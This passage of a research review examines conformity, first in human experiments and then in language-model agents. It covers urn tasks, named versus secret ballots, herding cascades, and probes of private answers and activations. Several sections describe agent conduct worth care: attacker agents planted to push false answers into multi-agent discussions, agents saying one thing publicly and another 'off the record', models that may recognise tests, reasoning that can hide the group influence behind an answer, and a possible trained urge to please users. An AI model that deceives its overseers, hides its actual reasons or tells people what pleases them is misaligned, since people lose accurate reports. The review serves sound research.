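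Differences in perceived accuracy do not seem to explain this result. Participants rated the flexible and stubborn human partners as about equally accurate. They also thought they had done worse than the stubborn partner, which should have made them follow him more. Instead, they followed him less as the experiment went on and followed the flexible partner more.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people sometimes change their answers for reasons other than accuracy. However, it identifies reciprocity as the reason, and people can return a favour without fearing disapproval. Partners could always see the revised answers, so the results don't show whether participants would have reciprocated in private. Revised estimates also had to fall between the two original ones, so participants couldn't react to a stubborn partner by moving further away.

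Mahmoodi and colleagues concluded that people show informational but not normative conformity towards computers. Their data support this only for reciprocity, which, as they note, is one of many social norms. Participants might still be afraid to disagree with a computer if it reported their answers to their coworkers.

### Judging a dissenter

People may also go along with a group because they expect it to punish dissent. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) proposed that this punishment may come from people who conformed without believing the group and who criticise dissenters to look sincere. They call it *false enforcement* when someone publicly enforces a norm that she does not privately support.

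In the first experiment, 52 students rated three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C contained added vinegar. Each student rated the wines fifth in a group of six, but a computer simulated the other five members. The first four praised A and rated B below C. After the student rated the wines, the sixth member disagreed with the first four and gave A and B the same high mark.

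Of the 51 students whose data remained, 27 (53%) rated B below A, although the wines were identical. Another 11 rated B above A, against the group, so some of the 27 probably preferred A because of random differences in tasting, not because they were conforming.

Next, the students marked each other's ability to judge wine. Half learned at this point that the group would see their marks, and the other half that their marks would be anonymous. They had already rated the wines, so this could not have affected those ratings. All the students had also seen the same ratings from the same people, so both halves had the same evidence when they marked each other for different audiences.

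Students who had gone along with the group gave the dissenter lower marks than the others in public, but higher marks in private. If the group had convinced them that B was worse, they should have marked the dissenter down in both conditions. Students who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both.

A second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately unintelligible academic text attributed to a fictitious Harvard professor. Sixty students rated the text in public after four simulated peers had praised it, and then rated their peers. Those who had praised the text rated their fellow conformers above the dissenter in public but rated both about the same in private, so this experiment provides less evidence that they secretly agreed with the dissenter.

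Another 16 students rated the text in private and gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4, compared with 2.73 among those who rated it in public. Willer and colleagues attribute the difference to social pressure. But the private raters apparently did not see the four favourable ratings, so the difference could also come from informational influence. A private group that had seen the same ratings would have separated the two explanations.

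The marks for the dissenter are better evidence of pressure, but they do not prove that people were trying to look sincere. Students chose for themselves whether to conform, and those who did may already have cared more about approval. They might have flattered the four people in the majority when those people could see the marks, without caring whether their own wine ratings looked sincere. A high private mark for the dissenter could also reflect admiration for her courage, which people might hide in public.

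A small pilot study suggests that this kind of pressure has limits. When the simulated peers praised the vinegary wine instead, the 18 participants ignored them and rated it well below wine B, which was untainted. Willer and colleagues suggest that, without more intense pressure, people may need to be somewhat unsure of the right answer before they conform and enforce the norm.

Criticising a dissenter also helps someone look sincere only if the audience believes her. Willer and colleagues report a third experiment in which enforcing a norm made a person seem to support it. However, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences are often alert to the possibility that enforcers are hiding their own deviance.

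When false enforcement works, it can sustain a preference-falsification cascade. A person who sees others criticise a dissenter will expect a penalty for dissenting, even if the critics privately agree with the dissenter.

### Adding an evaluator

Willer and colleagues told participants that the researchers would score everyone's ability and make the scores available to the group. Some participants may therefore have conformed to seem competent, and others to be liked. Because every participant heard about the scores, the experiments cannot separate these motives. A better test for a reputational motive is to add an evaluator in some conditions, pay participants according to how competent the evaluator thinks they are, and hide their answers from their peers.

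What the evaluator learns matters. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be able or unable, and she doesn't know which. An able adviser's private signal is always right, and an unable adviser's is right half the time, so her signal has a 3/4 chance of being right. Earlier speakers' answers put the probability of A at 2/3, but her own signal favours B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is now 0.40, so B is the better answer.

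The experimenter could pay an adviser 10 points for a correct answer, or 10 points multiplied by the probability the evaluator assigns to her being able. The evaluator knows the earlier speakers' answers and assumes that advisers report their own signals.

| What she earns points for | Expected points for A | Expected points for B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being right | 4.0 | 6.0 | B |
| Seeming able to an evaluator who learns the truth | 2.7 | 4.0 | B |
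| Seeming able to an evaluator who never learns the truth | 5.7 | 4.0 | A |

If the evaluator learns the truth, a correct answer raises his estimate of the probability that the participant is able from 1/2 to 2/3, and a wrong answer lowers it to zero. A participant who wants to seem able therefore gives the same answer as someone paid for accuracy. An experiment with this evaluator could not separate a reputational motive from informational influence.

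If he never learns the truth, he can judge her only against the earlier answers. An able adviser would answer A with probability 2/3 and an unable one with probability 1/2, so his estimate rises to 0.57 if she answers A and falls to 0.40 if she answers B. She should therefore copy the earlier speakers even though she thinks they are probably wrong. If participants switch from B to A when the experimenter replaces accuracy pay with this evaluation, the switch is good evidence of a reputational motive. Their peers never see the answer, so a wish for peer approval cannot explain it.

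A human evaluator makes the results harder to interpret. If he realises that advisers are answering A regardless of their signals, an answer of A should no longer impress him, so an adviser's choice depends on how sophisticated she thinks he is. The experimenter can avoid this by using a computer that applies an announced formula, which also leaves participants with no one to please.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani used both human and computer evaluators in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2023), a laboratory experiment on advisers who want to seem well informed. An adviser saw a private signal and sent a message to an evaluator, who then learned the truth and judged how well informed the adviser was. Advisers often misreported their signals, but were more truthful when the truth was more uncertain beforehand. Human evaluators had difficulty working out what the advisers were doing. In a simpler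 version with computer evaluators, advisers learned to respond to how the computer judged them.

Advisers in this experiment had no earlier speakers to copy, but what everyone knew beforehand played a similar role. When one answer already looks very likely, an adviser whose signal points the other way can protect her reputation by ignoring the signal. But because the evaluators learned the truth, she might give the same answer if she were paid to be right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that concern for reputation can stop people from sharing what they know than that it makes them copy against their own judgement.

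In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Fehrler and Hughes gave committee members a reason to seem competent and varied how much of the committee's discussion and voting outsiders could see. Greater transparency made the committees worse at combining their members' information.

In a committee like this, a change of audience also changes the evidence, because members who know that outsiders are watching may hide their signals during the discussion and leave their colleagues less informed when they vote. To measure how the audience affects a single member's vote, an experimenter could use scripted peers who make the same statements under every level of transparency. She would also need to tell the participant that the peers made those statements before learning who would see them. Otherwise, the participant might trust the statements less when outsiders were watching.

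## Urn tasks and secret ballots given to language models

Researchers have recently given language models both an urn task and a vote that is either named or secret. A language model is an AI system trained to continue text, and it acts on written instructions called a prompt. An experimenter can easily script peers by writing their answers into the prompt. She can also ask the same model the same question in public and in private without one answer affecting the other, because nothing carries over between separate runs, whereas Asch had to use different people. But the prompt is also the model's only source of information about its audience, so a sentence meant to change who is watching may also change how the model interprets the task.

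### An urn task in three professions

Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, adapted the urn game for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In place of urns, the models chose between two diagnoses, two verdicts or two kinds of investment, which were equally likely at the outset. A trial ran like this:

1. The model learned its role, for example as a clinician on a diagnostic panel.
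2. It received one private signal with a stated accuracy. Vomiting, for instance, pointed to appendicitis with a probability of 66.7%.
3. It saw the decisions of one to three advisers, labelled as humans or AIs. Each adviser was as accurate as the private signal.
4. It reasoned step by step, chose an answer and reported its confidence on a scale from 50 to 100.

Each model completed 52 trials per scenario three times. The stated accuracy was 55% in the legal scenario, 66.7% in the medical one and 70% in the investment one.

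The models nearly always chose the option that the evidence favoured. When that option was ahead by a single signal, they chose it in 94% of medical and legal trials and 85% of investment trials, and with stronger evidence they chose it almost every time. But they may have been just counting signals rather than applying Bayes' rule. Both methods give the same answer here, as they do with the basic urns, because all the signals in a scenario were equally accurate.

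Zhong and colleagues then estimated separate weights for the model's own signal and for the advisers, using the kind of regression described earlier. Bayes' rule gives every source a weight of 1 in this regression. In the legal scenario, the models gave human advisers a weight of 1.55, AI advisers 1.56 and their own signal 0.81. In the other two scenarios, all the weights were below 1. The researchers call the legal result "normative-like" and conclude that high uncertainty makes models rely too much on the crowd.

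The experiment cannot show that the cause was normative, because the researchers never varied the audience and so kept the switch s in the choice rule constant. A model that gives advisers too much weight may value agreement, like Lena in the earlier example, or may overestimate the advisers' accuracy, like Tomas.

### What accuracy the weights imply

The weights can be converted into the accuracy that the models seemed to attribute to each source. This requires assuming that the researchers coded each signal by its log-odds, as a benchmark of 1 implies. A model that gives weight b to a source of stated accuracy q then acts as if the accuracy were p, where

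p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)]^b

For legal advisers, q / (1 − q) is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Raising this to the power of 1.55 gives 1.37, so p is 0.58. The table shows the same calculation for the other sources, and how often the models chose their own signal when the evidence was evenly balanced.

| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight on own signal | Weight on human advisers | Implied accuracy of own signal | Implied accuracy of an adviser | Chose own signal when balanced |
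|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 40% |
| Medical | 0.667 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 54% |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 61% |

A weight of 1.55 means only that the models treated the legal advisers as right 58% of the time when the stated accuracy was 55%. The implied accuracy of advisers ranges from 58% to 65%, while the stated accuracy ranges from 55% to 70%, as if the models had pulled each stated figure towards a default of about 60%. Such a default would produce weights above 1 when the stated accuracy is low and below 1 when it is high, without any social motive. It would also be understandable, since it is hard to believe that experienced lawyers are right only slightly more than half the time.

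The models' reported confidence shows a similar pattern and doesn't depend on how the researchers coded the signals. Their average confidence was 68% when the evidence gave an option a 65% probability in the legal scenario, and 87% when it gave an option a 93% probability in the investment scenario. People in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments also seemed to respond too little to the quality of their evidence.

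The models gave more weight to legal advisers than to their own signal, although both were equally accurate. A general insensitivity to stated accuracy does not explain this. The models may have applied the default for experts to the advisers but not to the signal, which in the legal scenario was a fact such as "lack of direct evidence" and may seem less informative than a lawyer's verdict. Alternatively, training may have taught the models to agree with others. Zhong and colleagues raise this second possibility but do not claim to settle whether the behaviour is mimicry of human text or a learned way of pleasing people.

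The content of the scenarios probably matters. The medical and investment signals were almost equally accurate, at 66.7% and 70%, yet the models gave advisers slightly more weight than their own signal in the medical scenario and clearly less in the investment one. Such a small difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain this reversal. Because each accuracy appeared in only one scenario, the legal result may also be due to something about legal cases rather than to uncertainty.

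Zhong and colleagues also treat the balanced trials as evidence of normative influence, because the models chose their own signal only 40% of the time in the legal scenario. Goeree and colleagues found a rate of 85% among people. But a model that treats an adviser as right 58% of the time and its own signal as right 54% of the time should side with the adviser, so the 40% rate has the same possible causes as the weights.

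With these average weights, favouring the advisers could change the decision only in balanced trials. If Bayes' rule favours the model's own signal, at least as many advisers agree with that signal as disagree with it, so the weights favour it too. The task therefore gave the models almost no opportunity to follow a group against the evidence. An experimenter could create such an opportunity, as Koessler and colleagues did for people, by changing one number in the prompt so that the model's own signal is more reliable than its advisers' signals.

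The paper's regression also cannot show that all nine models share this way of weighing evidence, as the paper claims, because it assumed that every model gave the evidence the same weights. It let the models differ only in how much they leaned towards the first of the two options.

### A vote on apples and bananas

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, varied the audience. They told a model that it was one of 20 people at a meeting choosing a fruit to display in a room, that its "private preference" was for apples, and that the people it had asked informally all preferred bananas. The model then voted. The researchers also swapped the fruits and averaged the results, in case a model favored one of them.

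In one condition, the prompt described a named ballot in which everyone would see the model's vote, and in the other it described a secret ballot. The model saw the same opinions from the same people in both, so the secret ballot hid its vote without changing its information. The question has no right answer, so the others' opinions can have little informational influence. They do indicate what the group would like, and a considerate voter might follow them for that reason, but the same reason would apply in a secret ballot.

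The researchers then kept the ballot named and added one of two contrasts. In one, the vote either would or would not count in the model's performance review. In the other, the peers were either colleagues it would keep working with or strangers it would never meet again. To study informational influence, they told the model whether its peers had seen the room's wall colour and lighting. The table shows whether each addition made the six models vote with their peers more often.

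| Model | Named ballot | Performance review | Continuing relations | Better-informed peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | No | Yes, strongly | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes, to 100% | Yes | No clear rise | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | No | No | No |

Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. With a named ballot, Llama 3.1 70B voted with its peers every time, so its conformity could not rise further. The paper still counts it among the models that responded to the performance review. Telling the model that its vote would not be reviewed may have lowered its conformity in the comparison condition.

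GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the review. Because a review introduces an evaluator, this result fits the motive behind a reputational cascade better than a wish for the peers' approval. The evidence is still unclear, because no vote on fruit shows more competence than another and the model had to guess what a reviewer would reward.

The model may give colleagues' opinions more weight than strangers' because the colleagues are people it "has worked with before", so the two conditions differ in more than the audience. An experimenter could avoid this by describing the same past relationship in both conditions and varying only whether the group will meet again.

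Bito and colleagues generated 120 votes for each condition, but this is much less evidence than 120 human votes. For five of the models, they used settings that remove all or nearly all randomness, so most of the votes repeat the same answer to the same prompt. The experiment shows fairly clearly how these models respond to these sentences. It is less informative about how they would respond to other questions or to the same conditions worded differently.

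### Pressure, or a hint about the expected answer

The single sentence about the ballot may have created something like conformity pressure, or it may have revealed which answer the experimenter expected. The prompt was only a few lines long, so a detail about who would see the vote would be odd to include unless it mattered. A model trained on many stories and psychology textbooks could infer that people in this kind of scene go along with the group, and vote for bananas for that reason, even if it does not respond to anyone's approval. Human participants also guess what experimenters want, but they have a stake in how the people around them react, whereas the other people in the model's task existed only in the prompt.

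Telling the model that its ballot was secret may also have hinted that it should vote as it really wished. If so, the difference between the named and secret conditions would partly reflect the model voting more independently than usual in secret. The researchers had no condition that left the ballot undescribed. Adding one would show whether the sentence about the named ballot or the one about the secret ballot changed the votes.

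In the same study, an irrelevant detail also changed some models' votes. Bito and colleagues gave the models a history in which a speaker in a green shirt had repeatedly won the group's support. A different speaker then recommended a fruit. Three of the six models agreed with him more often when he wore a green shirt than when he wore a yellow one. One model did the reverse, and two never agreed with him. The shirt's color gave no information about the fruit and carried no threat of punishment. The three models that favored the green shirt seem to have picked up an association from the prompt, and they may have responded to the named ballot in the same way.

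Changing what the audience wants would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose the model consults peers who prefer bananas, but only a different group, who prefer apples, will see its vote. If the model responds to the approval of those watching, visibility should make it more likely to vote for apples. If the words "named ballot" just suggest a story about going along with one's peers, visibility should still move the model towards bananas. A shift towards apples would show that the model's answer depends on what its audience wants, which is the part of conformity pressure that matters for predicting what a group of agents will do. It would not show that the model wants approval, because the model might also infer that it should please whoever is watching.

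Bito and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model began its answer and subtracted those for the secret ballot from those for the named one. They did the same for better-informed and uninformed peers, then compared the two differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

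The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose quickly in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal representations. But the two comparisons also used different words, one about names and votes and the other about walls and lighting. Any two sentences on different subjects would probably produce different activations in the early layers, even if they gave the model the same reason to conform. A better test would use several wordings of each condition. The evidence for two mechanisms would be much stronger if the named ballot, the performance review and the continuing relations produced similar changes despite their different wording, and better-informed peers produced a different change.

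### Herding where no peer sees the choice

Models can also herd strongly when their individual choices are hidden from their peers. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. The new version used 13 models and 168,480 agents, each with its own age, gender, country and musical tastes.

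Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each song. For every model, one group of 1,440 agents chose independently. Eight groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in the same group, with the titles in random order. Eight more groups saw the titles ranked by these counts. The agents exchanged no messages, and the counts did not show who had recommended what.

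The researchers measured herding by how far each group's recommendations differed from those of independent agents. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/r) over all songs, where p is a song's share of the group's recommendations and r is its share among independent agents. If there were only two songs, which independent agents recommended equally often, and a group gave one of them 90% of its recommendations, the divergence would be 0.37.

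All 13 models diverged from their independent choices. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts and four times when the titles were also ranked. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when titles were ranked. The comparison with people is loose because the 2006 participants listened to real songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked.

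For the groups that saw counts in random order, the next table shows how well a song's popularity in a group matched its popularity among independent agents, and how well the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of all later agents. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Match with independent choices | Match between first 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 0.74 | 0.32 |
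| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 | 0.98 |

In the Gemma groups, later agents almost exactly reproduced whatever the first 30 happened to favour. The high figure for GPT-5 is weaker evidence that early choices influenced later ones, because its later agents chose much as independent agents did. Its early and late agents may have agreed largely because copies of one model have similar preferences.

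Peer pressure is unlikely to explain this herding. An agent had no reason to expect anyone to find out its choice, and Hashemi and colleagues note that their design included no sanctions and no incentives to conform. But the experimenter received every answer, so a trained tendency to give answers that users approve of could still have contributed.

Several other explanations remain. The agents were choosing songs to recommend to other people, and a song's past recommendations are reasonable evidence of what other people like. Relying on that evidence would be informational influence, but we can't tell how much of it was justified, because the songs had no true quality and the counts had no stated accuracy. Agents may also have treated a count of 200 as 200 separate judgements, even though most of those agents had seen the earlier counts. People made a similar mistake in the experiment by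 Eyster and colleagues. Or the agents may have assumed that numbers in the prompt were meant to be used.

Limiting agents to four songs can also produce herding, even if they judge every lyric honestly. Suppose agents recommend 80% of the songs they read, whatever the count. If a high count leads 30% of agents to read one song while 5% read another, the first gains 24 recommendations per 100 agents and the second gains 4. Popularity then affects which songs agents read but not how they judge them. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the groups diverged less, as this explanation predicts, though the main pattern remained. Reporting how often agents recommended the songs they read at each level of popularity would separate popularity's effect on attention from its effect on judgement.

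Newer models still follow a stated majority. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on sentences with a missing word. They told a model that up to ten other participants had chosen a word it chose less often when asked alone. With ten participants, the model's use of that word rose by 49 percentage points if it had also written the word unprompted, and by 30 points if it had never written the word but the meaning was close to that of the model's favourite. Its use of words with a very different meaning did not rise.

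Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call influence "informational" when it is towards a word the model had already written, and "normative" when it is towards a word the model had not written. They say these are only labels and don't imply that models feel social pressure. The conditions vary how plausible the group's answer is but not who will see the model's answer, so either motive could explain the result, as with Asch's change to the lengths of the lines.

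### Models that recognise the experiment

Language models are trained on text that describes the experiments researchers now give them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models. Researchers gave six recent models the instructions from these studies and asked them to infer what each study was about. The models were right in 65% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases for studies of conformity and peer influence, where no model scored below 78%.

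If a model recognises the experiment, its responses could be biased in opposite directions in the two kinds of design. An urn task with stated probabilities looks like an exercise on Bayes' rule, so a model that recognises it may give the textbook answer and appear more rational than it would elsewhere. A vote in front of unanimous peers looks like Asch's experiment, which is known for showing that people conform, so a model that recognises it may imitate a typical participant. It may also reproduce the finding that people conform less in private, creating a difference between named and secret ballots that an experimenter would take as evidence of pressure.

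*The PIMMUR Principles* also reran a herding experiment by Cho and colleagues (2025). In the original, a model answered a multiple-choice question, read how many other agents had chosen each answer, and could then change its own. In the new version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they said. Models changed their answers less often in the new version. The odds of a change were 1.54 times as high in the original. For example, if 40% of answers changed after a discussion, about 51% would change after reading the counts.

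An odds ratio of 1.54 is a moderate reduction, and a good deal of herding could remain after it, so the audit goes too far in concluding that the original herding was probably an artefact of the method. Besides making the experiment harder to recognise, the discussion gave the model less certain evidence of what the others think, because it had to infer their opinions from a conversation. This should also reduce informational influence. To isolate the effect of recognition, an experimenter would have to disguise the experiment while still telling the model exactly how many peers chose each answer.

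Recognising an experiment does not always lead a model to reproduce its result. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 30 classic social experiments in two ways. They asked each model to predict whether a change, such as allowing players to punish each other, would raise or lower an outcome. They also had the model play all the participants and checked which way the outcome moved. The score for each test was the share of results that matched the direction found in the human study minus the share that went the opposite way. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.85 for its predictions but only 0.45 when it played the participants.

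Giving GLM-5.3 historical material on the classic studies did not significantly change its score, which was 0.41. This is some evidence against the idea that models reproduce results from their training data, but it is not conclusive, because a model that already recognises an experiment would gain little from reading about it again. The wording of the instructions had a larger effect. Zheng and colleagues tried five paraphrases of the sentence that gave the participants their role, and the score ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. So if a model responds differently to a sentence describing a named ballot than to one describing a secret ballot, researchers need to test many wordings of both before attributing the difference to the audience.

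Several of the 30 experiments concerned social influence, and their results varied widely. In a task on repeated estimates and social information, every result went in the same direction as in the human study. In a task where popularity builds up in a cultural market, much as in the Music Lab, effects in the human direction were no more common than effects in the opposite direction. In another task, twelve simulated readers voted in turn on a comment that started with a score of −1, 0 or +1. People tend to vote up a comment that starts with a positive score. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, all twelve simulated readers voted the comment up whatever its starting score, so the starting score had not influenced them. An experimenter who saw only the condition with a positive score would have mistaken their agreement for a herd following the first vote.

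## Finding out what an AI agent answers in private

An AI agent that agrees with its peers may have changed its own answer, or it may only be stating theirs. Experimenters who study people check by asking again in private. An AI agent can be asked privately in the middle of a discussion without disturbing it, because the question runs as a separate call and isn't added to the transcript. Several studies from 2026 did this, with apparently opposite results. In some, agents went along with the group in public but dissented in private, while in one they adopted a false answer in private but seldom stated it in public.

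### Three ways to ask, and one to avoid

The simplest approach is to question each agent before the discussion starts. The group can't have influenced this answer, so it works as a baseline, but it doesn't show what the agent thinks once the discussion is under way. If an agent answers B beforehand and A during the discussion, the others may have persuaded it or only pressured it to go along. The researcher should keep the first answer out of the transcript the agent sees. Committing to an answer made Deutsch and Gerard's participants conform less, and an agent that can reread its first answer may do the same.

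Questioning an agent privately during or after the discussion can reveal whether it has changed its mind. The researcher gives the agent everything it has read so far in the discussion, asks the question again and hides its reply from the other agents. But the discussion is still in the prompt, so the agent may repeat what it has read. Promising privacy may also suggest to the agent that the researcher expects a different answer, as the words "secret ballot" may have done in the vote on fruit.

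The researcher can also read the model's activations, a method that doesn't depend on what the agent is willing to write. But the researcher has to know which fact to look for and in which layers, and a model can represent a fact without using it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but it isn't safe to treat this reasoning as a private answer. The model produces it under the same instructions as the public answer, so anything that pushes the answer towards the group can push the reasoning the same way. A model that is going to side with the group can list arguments for the group's answer without mentioning the group, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model was convinced by those arguments.

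Asking for reasoning can also change the answer. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each team's agents different clues to the same problem and privately asked every agent for its answer in each round. When the researchers switched reasoning off, agents that publicly stated the majority's answer were less likely to also give it in private.

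### When open disagreement is costly

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of public and private answers. Two agents running on the same model discussed a two-option decision, such as whether to promote an employee, for five rounds. At every turn, the researchers asked the agent for a public statement, which the other agent would read, and an off-the-record one, which the other agent would not read. Both requests included the same roles and history, so the agent had the same information for each.

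In the basic version, the first agent's two positions differed in 2.8% of turns. When the researchers added a past or future tie that gave the agent something to lose by openly disagreeing with the other agent, the positions differed in 39.9% of turns. The off-the-record request was the same in both versions, so the promise of confidentiality cannot by itself explain the rise. In one debate, an agent said off the record that it had sided with the committee partly to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still found the case for promotion too weak.

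This is good evidence that an audience can change what a model states when the prompt gives it a reason to care about that audience. The ten models differed widely, from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models may have been acting out a familiar story about a dependent colleague, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say that the off-the-record answer does not directly measure belief. Their measure also misses persuasion, because if an agent adopts its partner's position both in public and off the record, the two answers match and the turn counts as no effect.

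Mansuri and colleagues measured both private acceptance and public compliance in rounds where an agent's last private answer differed from what most of its peers had just stated. The *withholding rate*, c, is the share of these rounds in which the agent then stated the majority's answer. The *internalization rate*, a, is the share of those conforming rounds in which the agent also gave the majority's answer in private. The withholding rate therefore includes agents that changed their private answer, despite its name. If c is 0.6 and a is 0.5, then out of 100 agents that initially disagree, 60 state the majority's answer in public. Of those 60, 30 show private acceptance and 30 show only public compliance.

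The split matters for whether a group can correct itself. In the researchers' mathematical model, a small minority with the right answer grows only if the withholding rate is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents move to the right answer after stating their own view and hearing disagreement. With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is 0.55. If a were 0.1, the limit would be 0.86, because agents that keep their own answer in private can still voice it later. Telling agents to value cohesion raised the withholding rate. Reasoning models withheld their answers less often than other models, but their private answers moved to the majority more often, which lowered the limit.

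### A false answer that spreads in private

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of private change. Ten agents, all copies of one model, spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*. In some groups, one or three of the agents were attackers, told to argue for a particular false answer (for example, Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham). As with scripted peers, the experimenters fixed the attackers' answer, but the attackers chose their own words. The other agents received no warning.

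Each agent spoke once per round, in random order. After every round, the researchers questioned each ordinary agent in a separate call that included the last five rounds of discussion. Another language model classified these private answers and labelled each public message as endorsing the false answer, rejecting it, hedging or ignoring it. The study tested six models on 143 questions, chosen so that a model answering alone would almost never give the false answer.

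Without attackers, 0.6% of ordinary agents privately held the false answer at the end. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%. Huang and colleagues also compared public and private answers in *exposed turns*, messages that an ordinary agent posted after at least one attacker had spoken. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of exposed turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. The table shows how public messages varied with the private answer.

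| Private answer after the round | Endorsed the false answer in public | Hedged, ignored it or was off topic | Rejected it in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.3% | 35.8% | 61.9% |
| False | 34.3% | 58.3% | 7.4% |

Hardly any agents were in the first cell of the top row, where public compliance would put them. Private answers moved further than public ones, which looks like private acceptance. Timing does not explain the gap, since 87.7% of the turns with a false private answer after the round came from agents that had already given the false answer before the round began.

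The experiment's setup makes the low rate of public endorsement less surprising. The agents were chatting and didn't have to state an answer, and someone who agrees with a claim that others keep making has less reason to speak than someone who disagrees. The experiment was also unlikely to produce much compliance, because nothing in the prompt penalized disagreement and the attackers were a minority of the group.

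The effect did not require a group. When the researchers paired one attacker with a single ordinary agent, 45.6% of the ordinary agents ended on the false answer, compared with 39.3% in groups of ten with one attacker on the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant, but individual models showed opposite results. GPT-OSS-120B ended on the false answer more often in pairs (83%) than in groups (46%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so more often in groups (71%) than in pairs (47%).

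Endorsing a false answer in public may also lead an agent to adopt it in private. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false answer later gave it in private, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. But agents that were already close to switching may have been more likely to endorse the false answer, and Huang and colleagues note that only an experiment that controls what agents say could establish the cause.

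### Does the probe only repeat the discussion?

With three attackers, the five rounds shown in the probe could contain 15 messages arguing for the false answer. The probe also told the agent to base its reply on both its own knowledge and the group's discussion. An agent might therefore have reported what the group had said without accepting it.

To check, the researchers went back to the saved transcripts and asked some of the agents again with different instructions. The table gives the results after the last round with three attackers.

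| What the agent had to give | Agents giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| An answer based on its knowledge and the discussion (original probe) | 58.8% |
| The answer it believed itself | 53.1% |
| The same, with its own earlier messages shown as another agent's | 53.9% |
| The answer the group had settled on | 61.5% |

Of the agents that had given the false answer to the original probe, 86.4% gave it again as their own belief and 9.1% returned to the true answer. Some agents distinguished their own answer from the group's. Of the agents that said the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7% gave the true answer as their own. The reverse was rarer, with 7.6% of those that gave the false answer as their own saying the group had not settled on it.

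The check is fairly good evidence that agents were not just summarising the chat. It is weaker evidence of lasting acceptance, because every version of the question included the discussion. An agent asked for its own belief can answer with the name repeated most often in that discussion as easily as an agent asked for a summary.

Deleting the discussion would not show whether an agent had privately accepted an answer. Delayed retests are useful with people because they keep what they have accepted after a discussion ends. These agents kept nothing except the text, so without it the model would answer as it did at the outset, when 0.2% of private answers were false. Unless an agent keeps notes or has some other memory, private acceptance here can only mean acceptance while the conversation is in its context.

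### A fact that nobody states

An agent cannot copy a fact that appears nowhere in the discussion. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used this to look for traces of an agent's original answer. Their questions required an intermediate fact, which they call the bridge. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. A trial ran like this:

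1. The agent answered alone. Only agents that were right continued.
2. Three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain or Italy.
3. The agent answered again, usually with its first answer still in view.
4. The researchers read its activations at the point where the second answer began.

They used a *Jacobian lens*, a method that turns the activations in a middle layer into a ranking of the words the model is inclined to produce. The score is how often the original bridge ranked among the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated bridge did, averaged over layers chosen in advance. If the original bridge, Spain, made the top 100 in 90% of readings and the unrelated country did in 5%, the score would be 0.85.

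The researchers first tried the more direct method of looking for the agent's own answer to a multiple-choice question. They tested it on agents that a coordinator had ordered to report a different letter. The reading ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so they turned to the bridge. This method looks for one particular fact, whereas Bito and colleagues had compared activations under two prompts.

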